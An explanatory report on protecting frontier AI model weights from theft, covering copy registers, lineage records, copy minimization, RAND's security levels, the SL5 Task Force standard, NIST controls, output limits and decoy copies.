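# Inventories, lineage tracking and copy minimization for frontier model weights

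## What counts as a copy of a model's weights, and what a register of copies records

Once training ends, a large AI model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that training adjusted until the model did its job well. A model often has hundreds of billions of weights or more. To run it, an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised processors and feeds in text. Anyone who has the weights can do this without the developer. Frontier companies, which make the most capable models, therefore have a security reason to track how many copies of the weights exist, where each one is, and who is responsible for it.

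A copy register, or inventory of copies, lists every stored copy of a model's weights with its location, owner, purpose and approval. It usually goes together with copy minimization, the practice of authorising only as many copies, and letting only as many people make them, as the work requires.

### Why one copy is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on weights rather than training data and code because the weights are the product of the data, know-how and computing used in training. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing, at a reported cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights doesn't have to assemble those ingredients again. They need only processors to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of its calculations), which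 they may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running such a model below half a US cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), so the amount spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

An attacker needs to steal only one copy of a model's weights, so the model is only as well protected as its least secure copy. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", grouped with other attacks that bypass the main defences. Once a developer publishes the weights, there is no point in protecting particular copies, since anyone can download the files.

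Copying weights leaves the original file unchanged, so a developer will not discover the theft by finding a registered copy missing. The trace, if there is any, is either a record of the copying, such as a log entry or an unusual flow of data out of the building, or an extra copy somewhere. An unregistered copy is any copy that does not appear in the register, whether it was stolen, forgotten or made by an engineer in a hurry. Reconciliation means comparing the register with the copies found on machines the developer can search, so it will not find a copy on a thief's computer.

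Weights are easier to track in this way than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorise an architecture and leave with it, as RAND points out, whereas frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice. A later RAND report on algorithmic insights similarly notes that a developer can centralise weights on secured servers, while insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

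### Where the copies come from

Routine training creates many copies of a model's weights. A long training run uses many processors, some of which fail along the way, so the software regularly writes out a checkpoint, a saved state of the model from which the run can resume. *BitSnap* (2025), a paper on compressing checkpoints, gives the typical interval as every few hundred training steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts one checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model (a parameter is one learned number) at about 840 gigabytes, because for each parameter it holds a 4-byte weight and two more 4-byte values that the training algorithm needs for its next adjustment. The same model ready for use would take 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight. A register that lists only finished models omits checkpoints, even though they contain the same weights.

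The parts of a checkpoint may be stored in different places. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps small records of recent changes in the memory of the training machine and its neighbours, and moves the full saved state to remote storage in the background. In the *DataStates-LLM* (2026) experiments, the machines write the checkpoint in pieces from their own memory to a shared storage system. A register therefore needs rules for whether a set of pieces counts as one copy and whether a single piece counts as a copy.

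Once a model is trained, people make working copies of its weights. Researchers want a copy on their own cluster. Engineers fine-tune the model, or train it further on narrower material, and each fine-tuned version keeps most of the original's abilities. Every site that serves users needs the files close to its processors, and someone keeps backups in case a fire destroys a site.

Some copies leave the developer's premises. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which does nuclear weapons research for the US government, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network, as a shared resource for several national laboratories. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes a Vox article about the delivery of the weights, which says an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases. OpenAI presumably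 cannot search another organization's classified machine. One substitute for searching copies held by others is attestation, a signed statement from a chip about what hardware and software is running, which another party can check.

All of these are stored copies, meaning weights on a disk or another lasting medium. A loaded copy is the weights in a processor's memory while the model runs, and it normally disappears when the machine shuts down. A developer with many users runs the same model many times in parallel, so loaded copies can easily outnumber stored ones. Training also creates loaded copies. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts, the machines that generate the attempts repeatedly need updated weights, as Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*. The Chinese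 developer Moonshot says its tool *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026) replaces the weights of Kimi-K2, a model with 1 trillion parameters, across thousands of processors in about 20 seconds. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports cutting an update of the same model from 53 seconds to 7.2. To do this, the training machines kept an additional loaded copy in their ordinary memory, purely for speed, which took up 32 gigabytes for each training process.

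At that pace nobody can approve loaded copies one at a time. A developer can still list the machines that may hold them.

### Twelve copies, or 512, or one

A hypothetical laboratory has one finished model with 1 trillion parameters. At 2 bytes each, the weights take 2 terabytes. The laboratory keeps 2 copies at its training site, 1 on a research cluster, 6 at serving sites and 3 as backups. These 12 stored copies total 24 terabytes, which a single large hard drive can hold. Another 500 copies are loaded in processors' memory to process users' requests.

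The number of copies depends on what is counted. The laboratory has twelve stored copies, or 512 copies if loaded ones are included. All twelve stored copies have identical contents, so someone counting different models would say one. An administrator who thinks of backups as insurance might leave them out and say nine.

The count of twelve is also correct only if the laboratory deleted its intermediate checkpoints. If it had kept the last ten, the count would be 22. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses a figure of 12 bytes per parameter, at which those ten would fill 120 terabytes, five times as much as the twelve finished copies together. If the researchers fine-tune their copy, its contents change, and a count of identical files gives eleven, although a thief could use any of the twelve.

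If a company tells its board that it has "twelve copies" of a model's weights, the number means little unless the company also says what it counted. The workable rule is to give every stored copy, including checkpoints and fine-tuned versions, its own entry in the register, and to list separately the machines on which loaded copies may run.

### Listing copies, tracing descent, cutting the number

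No single tool handles inventory, lineage tracking and copy minimization, though people often talk as though one did. The copy register handles the inventory. It lists each physical copy separately, so two identical files on two disks need two entries.

A lineage record traces a model back to the data, code and earlier models it came from. It describes models rather than individual copies, so the invented laboratory's record would be the same if there were forty copies instead of twelve. Similarly, a model registry, software that catalogues model versions and their history, does not necessarily track every physical copy, so an engineer may see version 1.0 listed once, however many disks hold it. Where no lineage record exists, or nobody trusts it, researchers can use a weight-lineage test, a statistical test of whether one model's weights derive from another's.

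A laboratory can limit the number of copies by deleting existing ones, refusing requests for new ones, or moving work to a place that already has one. RAND advises developers to centralise their copies. A register does not reduce the number of copies by itself, and every copy it lists is still a target. But without a register, a laboratory that says it has cut down to three copies has no record to check that claim against.

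### The ancestors in ordinary computer security

Security administrators have long kept lists like this. The standard American catalogue of security measures is SP 800-53, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It calls each measure a "control" and gives it a code. Two of these controls together come close to a copy register.

CM-8, System Component Inventory, requires an organisation to keep a current list of all the hardware, software and firmware in a system, without counting anything twice. NIST suggests recording details such as each component's owner, version number, machine name, serial number and physical location. Software installed on several systems may appear several times in a central inventory, provided that each entry states which system it belongs to. Optional extensions of CM-8 add a named person, position or role responsible for each component, tracking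 by geographic location, and automatic detection of unauthorised components. When the organisation detects one, it cuts it off from the network, isolates it or alerts staff. NIST does not expect the list to be perfect, because virtual machines (computers that exist only as software) are hard to monitor when they are not in use and so are invisible to the network. A backup stored offline presents much the same difficulty.

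CM-12, Information Location, covers information rather than equipment. It requires an organisation to document where a given kind of information is, on which components, who has access to those components, and every change of location. It covers places where information is "processed and stored", which for weights means both loaded and stored copies. According to Open Security Architecture's *CM-12 Information Location*, the control was new in the catalogue's fifth revision and applies to systems of moderate and high impact. An extension calls for automated tools to find the information. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management*, from the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces the catalogue as of May 2026 and includes CM-8, CM-12 and that extension.

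However, CM-12 applies to "organization-defined information", which each company specifies for itself, so a company can comply fully without mentioning weights.

NIST is now writing supplements that adapt the catalogue to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (renamed in October 2026 to use the US administration's new term for AI) lists model weights among the components the supplements address, and includes plans for a developer supplement, which is not yet finished. In an outline from January, NIST (2026) expected to finish the series in 2027. The outline's sample list of controls for a different supplement, on predictive AI, includes neither CM-8 nor CM-12. NIST calls the list incomplete and assumes that organisations already apply the controls for moderate-impact systems, which include both. NIST therefore seems to assume that developers already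 apply CM-8 and CM-12, which leaves each developer to fill in the blank in CM-12.

### A register entry, field by field

Here is a full entry for the invented laboratory's research copy.

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | W-0003 | One number per copy, so that nobody counts it twice |
| Content hash | SHA-256, 5be1…90c4 (shortened) | Shows whether the contents are still the approved ones |
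| Location | Research cluster, building 2, room 114 | Tells a searcher where to look |
| Device | Storage array, serial number RS-2207 | Ties the copy to one piece of equipment |
| Custodian | Head of research computing | The person to call when something goes wrong |
| Purpose | Experiments on how the model represents facts | The reason to keep it |
| Approver | Chief security officer, 2 November 2026 | Separates a permitted copy from a convenient one |
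| Expiry | 31 January 2027 | The date for deleting it or asking again |
| Parent model | Base model B-4, which the laboratory fine-tuned into the finished model | The link to the lineage record |

The identifier, location, device and custodian fields come almost directly from CM-8. NIST does not suggest purpose, approver or expiry there, but CM-8 lets an organisation add whatever it needs, and copy minimization depends on these three fields. Without an expiry date, the copy in room 114 will probably remain after the experiments end, since no one has a reason to go back and delete it.

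The content hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's exact bytes, so any change to the file changes the hash. For example, the page *K2 / model-00003-of-00027.safetensors* on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models, shows a 4.86-gigabyte file with a 64-character fingerprint. That file is the third of 27 that make up K2, a different and far smaller model than Kimi-K2. A register entry for a whole copy therefore needs either a list of fingerprints or one fingerprint computed from that list.

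A hash can identify only exact copies. Suppose a researcher saves W-0003 again at 1 byte per number to make it cheaper to run. This produces a quantised copy, one whose numbers are stored with fewer bits. It takes up 1 terabyte instead of 2 and behaves much like the original, but its hash is completely different from the one in the register. The copy needs its own entry, with the finished model as its parent. Without that entry, a search for known hashes will not find the file, and the laboratory has to rely on other signs, such as a very large file that no one can account for.

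## RAND's security levels: from searching for copies to approving each one

Most current proposals for limiting copies of weights start from RAND's 2024 report. Some AI developers now describe their protection by the report's security levels, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is named after the highest one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on protecting research know-how, builds on the same levels and renames them WSL1 to WSL5, where W stands for weights.

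RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at one. The others were government security specialists, people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. With their help, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they have, and estimated each class's chance of success at each of the 38 ways of stealing weights. A security level is the protection a company needs to stop one class of attacker, and it includes every measure from the levels below. As a rule, a measure against a particular attack belongs to the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of succeeding at that attack.

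The last column below gives the estimate for one attack, exploiting a poorly protected extra copy.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Upper size of the operation | Chance of exploiting an extra copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | 20–40% |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | 20–40% |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | 40–60% |
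| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in their standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Over 80% |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Over 80% |

These figures are expert judgements, and RAND did not test whether any of the measures works. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of scores, so each figure is a rough middle of their opinions, not a calculated average. The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about state intelligence services. They differed relatively little over the extra copy and over most ordinary computer attacks. RAND says the levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

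### The copy nobody protects

According to RAND, extra copies can arise in two ways. People may make them on purpose, such as backups or a research team's local copies, but the security team doesn't know about them or hasn't invested in protecting them. Copies may also be left behind by accident and forgotten, such as checkpoints from training or a researcher's "temporary" copy.

A copy register helps with copies that the security team doesn't know about. It does much less for a known but neglected backup, which would have a complete entry in the register and still be as easy to steal as before.

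RAND's examples come from outside AI. A thief stole a laptop onto which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had copied records of 17.5 million veterans and serving military personnel. Attackers exploited backups of user data that Uber kept outside its main production systems, with weaker protection. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held patrol details, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen. Several companies threw out hard drives without properly destroying the data on them.

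None of these cases involved a model, although RAND separately cites Llama and Mistral as evidence that leading models do leak. The Heathrow case is a weak guide because a frontier model is too big for most USB sticks. But any company with terabytes of weights could have backups in a less secure environment or badly erased drives.

A model is only as well protected as its least secure copy, so RAND treats an extra copy as a separate way in. More guards or stronger encryption at the main site would not protect that copy. RAND estimates that an amateur with $1,000, attacking a company with ordinary, widely available security, has a 20–40% chance of making real progress towards the weights through an extra copy, and at most a 20% chance through a flaw in the code that controls access. These odds already allow for the possibility that the company has no stray copy. The amateur's chance of stealing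 the whole model is lower, because the estimates count any real progress as success.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the weights can also reveal to the thief some of the methods used to make them.

### SL2: any number of copies, if they follow the rules

RAND says very little about copies at SL1. A company at this level keeps its weights mainly with an ordinary cloud provider, encrypts them as best it can and logs who opens them. It trusts employees to keep sensitive files on company equipment.

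The rules on copying begin at SL2. Weights may be stored only on servers, not on laptops or other local devices, and those servers must encrypt the weights and control who can access them. Staff can still make copies, and RAND accepts that there may be "multiple untracked copies" inside the company's network, for instance because a researcher has moved the weights to another server to work on them. Every copy, tracked or not, must meet the same storage and access rules. To enforce this, the company either installs controls that block copies that break the rules or regularly searches its network for them.

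Unlike reconciliation, a search of this kind would not flag an unrecorded copy that follows the rules. Suppose a researcher at the hypothetical laboratory with twelve stored copies makes a thirteenth on a properly encrypted server. A team searching under SL2 would find the copy and take no further action because it follows the rules, but a team with a copy register would notice that the copy has no entry and ask who made it and why.

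RAND doesn't say how often to search or what to look for. The search also covers only the company's own network, so it would miss a backup drive on a shelf and a copy at a partner's site.

RAND's summary of SL2 is stricter than its detailed list. In the summary, RAND calls it critical to centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on that. This is hard to reconcile with tolerating untracked copies. A company could perhaps do both by letting researchers copy freely among a few monitored servers, but it then wouldn't know how many copies those servers held.

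SL2 also does not cover malicious insiders, whom RAND describes as one of the biggest risks for a company at this level. Many of the changes at SL3 address this risk.

### SL3: approval for each copy

At SL3 the weights are kept in a small number of centrally managed locations. There may be separate copies for training, research and serving users. Anyone who needs another full copy, for example to set up a new data centre, must get approval for that particular copy from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The number of copies must be fixed and approved in advance, and the company monitors and records the copying.

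Those records would add up to most of a copy register, although RAND doesn't call them one. They would leave out any copy made before the rule took effect. The rule also doesn't specify when a copy must be deleted, so the list would never shrink at a company that did only what RAND describes. RAND doesn't suggest how many copies are reasonable either. Twelve or forty would satisfy the rule, as long as the right people had agreed to the number beforehand.

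Requiring an executive to approve each copy suits finished models better than checkpoints, which are created too often. Loaded copies raise the same problem, since RAND lists duplicating a production model as an example of copying that needs approval. A sensible adaptation would be to approve a site once, with a limit on the checkpoints it may keep and a list of the machines that may load the model. RAND doesn't spell this out, even though it includes leftover checkpoints in its examples of dangerous copies.

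SL3 also separates the right to use weights from the right to read them. RAND would let nobody read the files directly, not even authorised staff, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. Staff would work through one of three kinds of restricted access:

- **Vetted software.** The security team approves particular programs that are hard to misuse for extracting weights. The simplest takes text in and gives text out, which is all that a customer gets.
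- **Limited output.** A researcher may run any code on a secure server that holds the weights, but the server returns only a small amount of data.
- **An isolated network.** A researcher may do anything with the weights, on machines with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later essay by Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, recommends that US government agencies help companies set up all three.

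At SL3, RAND caps the number of people who can hold each kind of privilege. Up to 100 people may run their own code with limited output, up to 50 may use the isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Nobody has permanent access, and people must renew their permissions periodically. If the three groups didn't overlap, they would total 170 people.

### Twenty people, or hundreds

This was far from normal practice in 2024. Sella Nevo said that year in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies taking security most seriously. Nevo also thought that companies were still centralising their copies.

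Nevo used a calculation to explain why hundreds is too many. Suppose a chief executive is 98% sure that each of 50 employees would never steal the weights. The chance that none of them would is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance that at least one would. Nevo also doubted that any chief executive has 50 employees who deserve 98% confidence, because the weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars and outsiders may bribe or threaten staff.

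The calculation is rough, as Nevo acknowledged. The 98% is an assumption, and the calculation treats each person's honesty as independent of everyone else's. But it is useful for comparing RAND's measures. For the 20 people who may copy weights at SL3, the same assumption gives a 33% chance that at least one is dishonest, which is about half the figure for 50 people but still high. However, none of the 20 can make a copy alone, because several people have to approve it. If a theft needs two dishonest people, the chance that there are at least two among the 20 is about 6%, and those two would still have to find each other and get past the executive. Under these assumptions, requiring joint approval helps more than cutting the group from 50 to 20. The benefit disappears if approvers sign requests without checking them, because a thief then doesn't need a dishonest accomplice.

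The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company can't secure its weights without cutting access aggressively, for example to the low tens of people. Others said such a deep cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's caps fall between the two positions. RAND argues that improving restricted access would make the choice less painful, since people could keep working with the weights without being able to take them.

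Whether that is true depends on the work. RAND concedes that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how models work internally), don't fit any of its three kinds of access, because they give the user the full weights. A company moving to SL3 would have to rebuild or replace those tools. Nevo expected many employees to object to working only through pre-approved programs, and said some had already complained during the interviews for the report. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that the companies do, in some sense, need to give hundreds of people access, including model developers, infrastructure engineers and interpretability researchers. Some researchers say certain interpretability work needs free access to large amounts of the weights, but others disagree. Nevo said those who need it can work in the isolated room.

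The isolated room is probably the weakest part of this answer. RAND admits that it costs more than the other options and is harder to scale, and a company with 200 interpretability researchers couldn't fit them all under a cap of 50. The experts largely agreed on the SL1 and SL2 measures, which include searching for rule-breaking copies, but disagreed more about the details of SL3. So searching has broader support than these particular caps.

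### Limits on what can leave

Limits on copying do little good if someone with access can send the weights out a piece at a time. RAND's second kind of access deals with this by limiting the total data that comes out, whatever it contains. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however the attack worked. Unlike a search for known files, this limit doesn't require the company to recognise the weights.

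For SL3, RAND suggests giving each approved researcher about 1 gigabyte of output a month. When judging whether that limit is low enough, it recommends assuming that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of its size in memory, because models still work reasonably well at 4 bits per weight and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. For the hypothetical laboratory's 2-terabyte model, that means planning as if 200 gigabytes were enough. One researcher would need almost 17 years to take out that much, but fifty researchers together could do it in four months, so RAND wants a hard limit on the number of accounts with a quota. Its example is 50 accounts, although the same benchmark allows 100 people this kind of access.

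RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1% of the size of the weights per year, or 20 gigabytes for this model. If that limit covers everyone, it conflicts with RAND's quotas for individual researchers, because two researchers using their full quotas would exceed it. RAND presents all these figures as examples, so a company would have to work out its own.

Engineering can reduce the inconvenience for researchers. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that a picture of a graph uses up a lot of a researcher's data allowance. If the server sent only the data points and the researcher's own computer drew the graph, it would use far less. Nevo thought a limit of about 100 bits per second could work for one person, since people can't take in information much faster than that.

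The experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some told RAND that the limits are extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others said they are ineffective and can't be imposed without seriously harming it. The limits also protect only files much larger than the company's normal output, so smaller weights would weaken them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that weights might compress well below the 4 bits per parameter that RAND assumes. RAND says the approach may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous.

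### A decoy copy

SL3 also includes a honeypot, which is a decoy copy of the weights. The security team puts files that look like weights on a server that no employee has access to, deliberately leaves the server poorly protected, and sets an alarm to go off if anyone opens the files. A theft of the real weights may go unnoticed, but nobody has a legitimate reason to open the decoy. RAND hopes the alarm will expose a thief before they reach the real weights, or at least sooner than they would otherwise be detected. Most employees should not know which decoys exist.

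RAND says many experts believe that decoys don't work, but it doesn't give their reasons. One fairly clear weakness is that a decoy can catch an intruder who is looking around but is unlikely to catch an employee who already knows where the real weights are. That makes decoys a poor defence against the insiders whom SL3 is supposed to stop. RAND still asks for better and more closely watched decoys at SL4.

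If a company uses both decoys and a copy register, a search for unregistered copies would find the decoys and set off their alarms. Whoever runs the search therefore needs to know about the decoys, which adds to the small number of people who do.

### SL4 and SL5: isolating the storage

From SL4 upwards, RAND is mostly concerned with what surrounds each copy. Weights may be stored only at protected sites that are physically separate from everything else, with a few defined connections to the outside. A site can be one machine or a whole data centre, and there can be several, each with its own copy. RAND doubts that a cloud provider's standard service could meet this requirement. Third parties are never allowed access to the weights.

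At this level the output limit covers every connection, and hardware enforces it, for example through cables with limited capacity. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also relies on such hardware caps. RAND suggests limiting total output per year to about 5% of the size of the weights, but says more research is needed to set the figure properly.

For a popular service, this limit works against copy minimization. For the 2-terabyte model, the 5% limit is 100 gigabytes a year. In 2024 Nevo gave 80,000 Hours an estimate of at least 100 billion bits of ChatGPT answers a day, or 12.5 gigabytes. A site carrying that traffic would use up its yearly allowance in eight days. If the limit applies to each site separately, as RAND's wording suggests, the laboratory would need about 46 serving sites to carry that traffic for a year, up from six now, and each would hold its own copy of the weights.

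*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes two ways to ease the conflict. Ordinary text compresses very well and weights generally don't, so a company that compresses its answers can set a tighter limit and still deliver them. The paper also proposes that the most capable models send only a few bits in answer to questions from a weaker model, which would write the text for users.

Isolation also needs constant checking, so at SL4 the company runs software inside the protected site that keeps trying to contact the internet. One expert told RAND that classified government networks, which run similar tests, have about 300 unintended communications a year.

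SL5 adds two options for storage. The first is a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave it each month by any route, and only after several people have reviewed the data. The devices that carry the data out must be too small to hold 1% of the weights, and nobody may work with the system alone. RAND expects training to happen on a network like this.

The second option is a sealed device that stores the weights and runs the model but cannot output the weights. It would resemble the hardware security modules that already protect important cryptographic keys, which can use a key without revealing it. RAND expects companies to use such devices wherever they serve a model, including at customers' own sites, so OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos would have to run inside one. A popular model would need many of these devices, but the number of copies would matter less than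 it does at SL3, because a thief who stole a device would still have to break it open to read the weights.

In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet achievable and that it knew of no working device of this kind. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND left open whether one sealed device should be able to pass its weights to another. That would let a company add capacity quickly, but it would also give the weights a way out of the device.

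## The SL5 standard: keeping every copy inside a few isolated sites

In 2024 RAND described SL5 as a level no company could yet reach. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, has been working out what a company would have to build to reach it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the group as a project of the institute, a US non-profit, and lists Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner as its leaders.

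The Task Force published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. Thiergart, Reiner and four colleagues wrote it with help from about 100 specialists, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government security staff and data centre operators. The acknowledgements list the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though the Task Force notes that a listing does not imply endorsement. The standard aims to enable companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

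Because of that aim, the first version covers measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, suitable chips and vetted staff. The Task Force wrote them as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, keeping NIST's controls, filling in some of their blanks and adding guidance for AI companies. The overlay has 43 controls from ten of SP 800-53's control families. Eleven deal with protecting systems and communications, and nine with the supply chain.

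### Where the weights may be

The rules apply to "covered models", which are models that pass capability thresholds the company sets. The company keeps its work on these models on a network with no outside connections. This network can extend over several data centres and offices joined by encrypted links. All its equipment must be in a Red Zone, a hardened area modelled on the rooms where US agencies handle secret intelligence. Two people with the highest of the Task Force's five staff clearances must be present there at all times, and they must escort anyone without that clearance.

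The network contains smaller isolated areas called Weight Enclaves. Any system that needs direct access to a covered model's weights must run in one, whether for training, running, fine-tuning or studying the model. Every program must be tested and digitally signed before it runs there, so staff can't write and try out code inside an enclave. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave. A company may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network.

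If the hypothetical laboratory with twelve stored copies designated its model as covered, the biggest change would be removing the six copies at serving sites, because a network with no outside connections can't answer the public's questions. The Task Force accepts this because it expects the value of the most capable models to come increasingly from a company's own research. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the standard came out, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether companies could keep running models at all under SL5.

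Most companies were far from this at the time. Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2 and above, and guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. This informal estimate is now a year and a half old.

The Task Force defines Red Zones as the areas where people may store or process protected information, and requires an enclave only for systems that use the weights directly. Taken literally, these rules would let a company keep a backup drive in a Red Zone cupboard outside any enclave, though the Task Force probably doesn't intend that. It also hasn't decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how much data may leave the enclave.

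The Task Force's plans for chips would reduce the number of readable copies, not the total number. It wants weights to be decrypted only inside the processor and encrypted again before they leave it, so that the surrounding computer can't read them. A copy on that computer's disk would then be useless without the key. Current chips don't fully do this. The memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, relies on a separate processor, and Nvidia doesn't claim that its protections withstand physical attacks. The Task Force warns that chip makers take years to develop new security features.

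### Drives that nobody has to count

Moving weights from one enclave to another will usually exceed the limit on outgoing data. The Task Force requires such transfers to go on encrypted physical media "with appropriate physical safeguards", which it doesn't specify. Its dual-authorization rule requires two people to approve sensitive operations, and for operations on weights, one of them must hold the highest clearance. Each company decides which operations count as sensitive, though copying weights to a drive presumably would.

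If the hypothetical laboratory's research cluster is at a different site from its training machines, and the researchers want a fresh checkpoint every week, the laboratory has to make 52 deliveries a year. Each delivery puts a copy on a drive that leaves the enclave, and the copy remains on the drive until someone erases it.

NIST's catalogue covers this problem in a family of controls called Media Protection. CSF Tools' *MP* lists a transport control that requires an organisation to protect media outside controlled areas and maintain accountability for them. The storage control requires the organisation to secure media until someone destroys or erases them, and NIST's commentary on it, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, mentions inventories and a procedure for checking items out and back in. The first version of the SL5 standard relies on couriers to move weights, but none of its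 43 controls comes from this family, so it doesn't make anyone responsible for counting the drives.

The standard also has no register of copies. It omits CM-8 and CM-12, the two NIST controls closest to one. Its only inventory is a list of suppliers, so a company could comply without recording which of its drives hold model weights.

The standard may reasonably leave a register for later, because it deals with long preparations and a company can set up a register much faster than it can build a windowless, shielded data centre. The Task Force says SL5 needs many more controls, and plans to build the full version on the US Defense Department's rules for secret information, which draw on FedRAMP's strictest set. Those rules would bring in the ordinary inventory controls, but they still wouldn't require a company to list its weights, since CM-12 leaves that choice to the company.

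Other standards have this gap too. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, found that widely used security standards don't define weights and checkpoints as critical data. It recommends treating the places that store checkpoints as highly sensitive systems.

The missing register matters most for the drives that leave the enclaves. An unregistered copy inside an enclave is protected by the same walls, guards and data limit as the registered ones, so it gives a remote attacker little extra help. The drives lose all of that protection once they leave. A company following the standard should therefore start its register with the drives and the people who hold the keys to them.

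### NIST's draft for AI data centres

NIST has begun its own guidance on AI data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), the July draft of NIST's SP 800-239, compares these centres with scientific supercomputers and describes the additional threats. The draft contains no inventory of weights or copies, so it doesn't fill the gap either.

Guo and Tomlinson address the subject indirectly in three passages. They want operators to sort raw data, intermediate data and models, including weights, by how much protection each needs, and to keep chain-of-custody records that follow data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights. They also suggest using the history of model versions, and of who opened them, to establish where a model came from and spot unusual behaviour.

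The chain-of-custody records would form much of a lineage record, but they stop once the weights exist, which is when a copy register would begin. The access history could help reveal copying if it covers every place the weights are. Guo and Tomlinson discuss checkpoints mainly as a way to keep training going when hardware fails.

The draft is voluntary, and NIST took comments on it until 25 September 2026. But in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein points out that earlier NIST publications have become requirements for government contractors and thinks this one might too. If the final version still lacks an inventory of weights, government contracts based on it probably won't require one.

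### Training in several places at once

The Task Force's rule against connecting enclaves conflicts with how some companies now train models. Machines at different sites that train one model together have to keep exchanging gradients, the corrections each site calculates for the weights. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which has linked data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can work on the same model, getting around the limits on power and cooling at any one site.

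A full set of gradients has about as many numbers as the model has weights. For the hypothetical laboratory, one exchange would be 2 terabytes, the same size as the finished model. A connection fast enough for the gradients is therefore fast enough for a thief to send out the weights. RAND suggested a yearly limit for SL4 of 5% of the size of the weights, and a single exchange would use up 20 years of that allowance. Compressing the gradients or sending them less often would help, but ordinary training exchanges them at every step.

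The Task Force doesn't know whether even several encryption devices in a row would protect a long-distance connection between sites from the most capable states, and it lists this as one of three questions that could change the whole design. It already requires two devices from different suppliers on the ordinary links between sites, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. If several devices wouldn't be enough over long distances, the Task Force says, relying on physical media could severely restrict training across sites or rule it out.

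It offers one speculative workaround, carrying gradients between sites once a day during reinforcement learning. If two sites each send the other a drive every day, that makes 730 deliveries a year. Someone who also had an earlier checkpoint might be able to work out the new weights from the gradients, so a register would need a rule for these drives too, even though they don't hold copies of the model.

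A company could avoid the conflict by training at one site. It would then have fewer copies to protect, but that site's power supply and chips would limit the size of its largest model. A competitor without the restriction could train across several sites.

### A building that only runs models

The conflict disappears if a site never trains models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres built only to run finished models and protect them at SL5. RAND says companies could build them now with proven technology, a more optimistic view than it took in 2024.

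The design divides the centre into strictly separate parts and joins them with data diodes, links that physically carry data in one direction only. Weights could come in through a link that can carry nothing back. Answers have to get out, so at least one link must point outwards, and the security of the weights depends on keeping them away from that link. To do this, RAND relies on mathematical proofs that the rules for passing data between the parts work as intended. It also keeps every component as simple as possible, since a machine with fewer functions gives an attacker fewer ways in.

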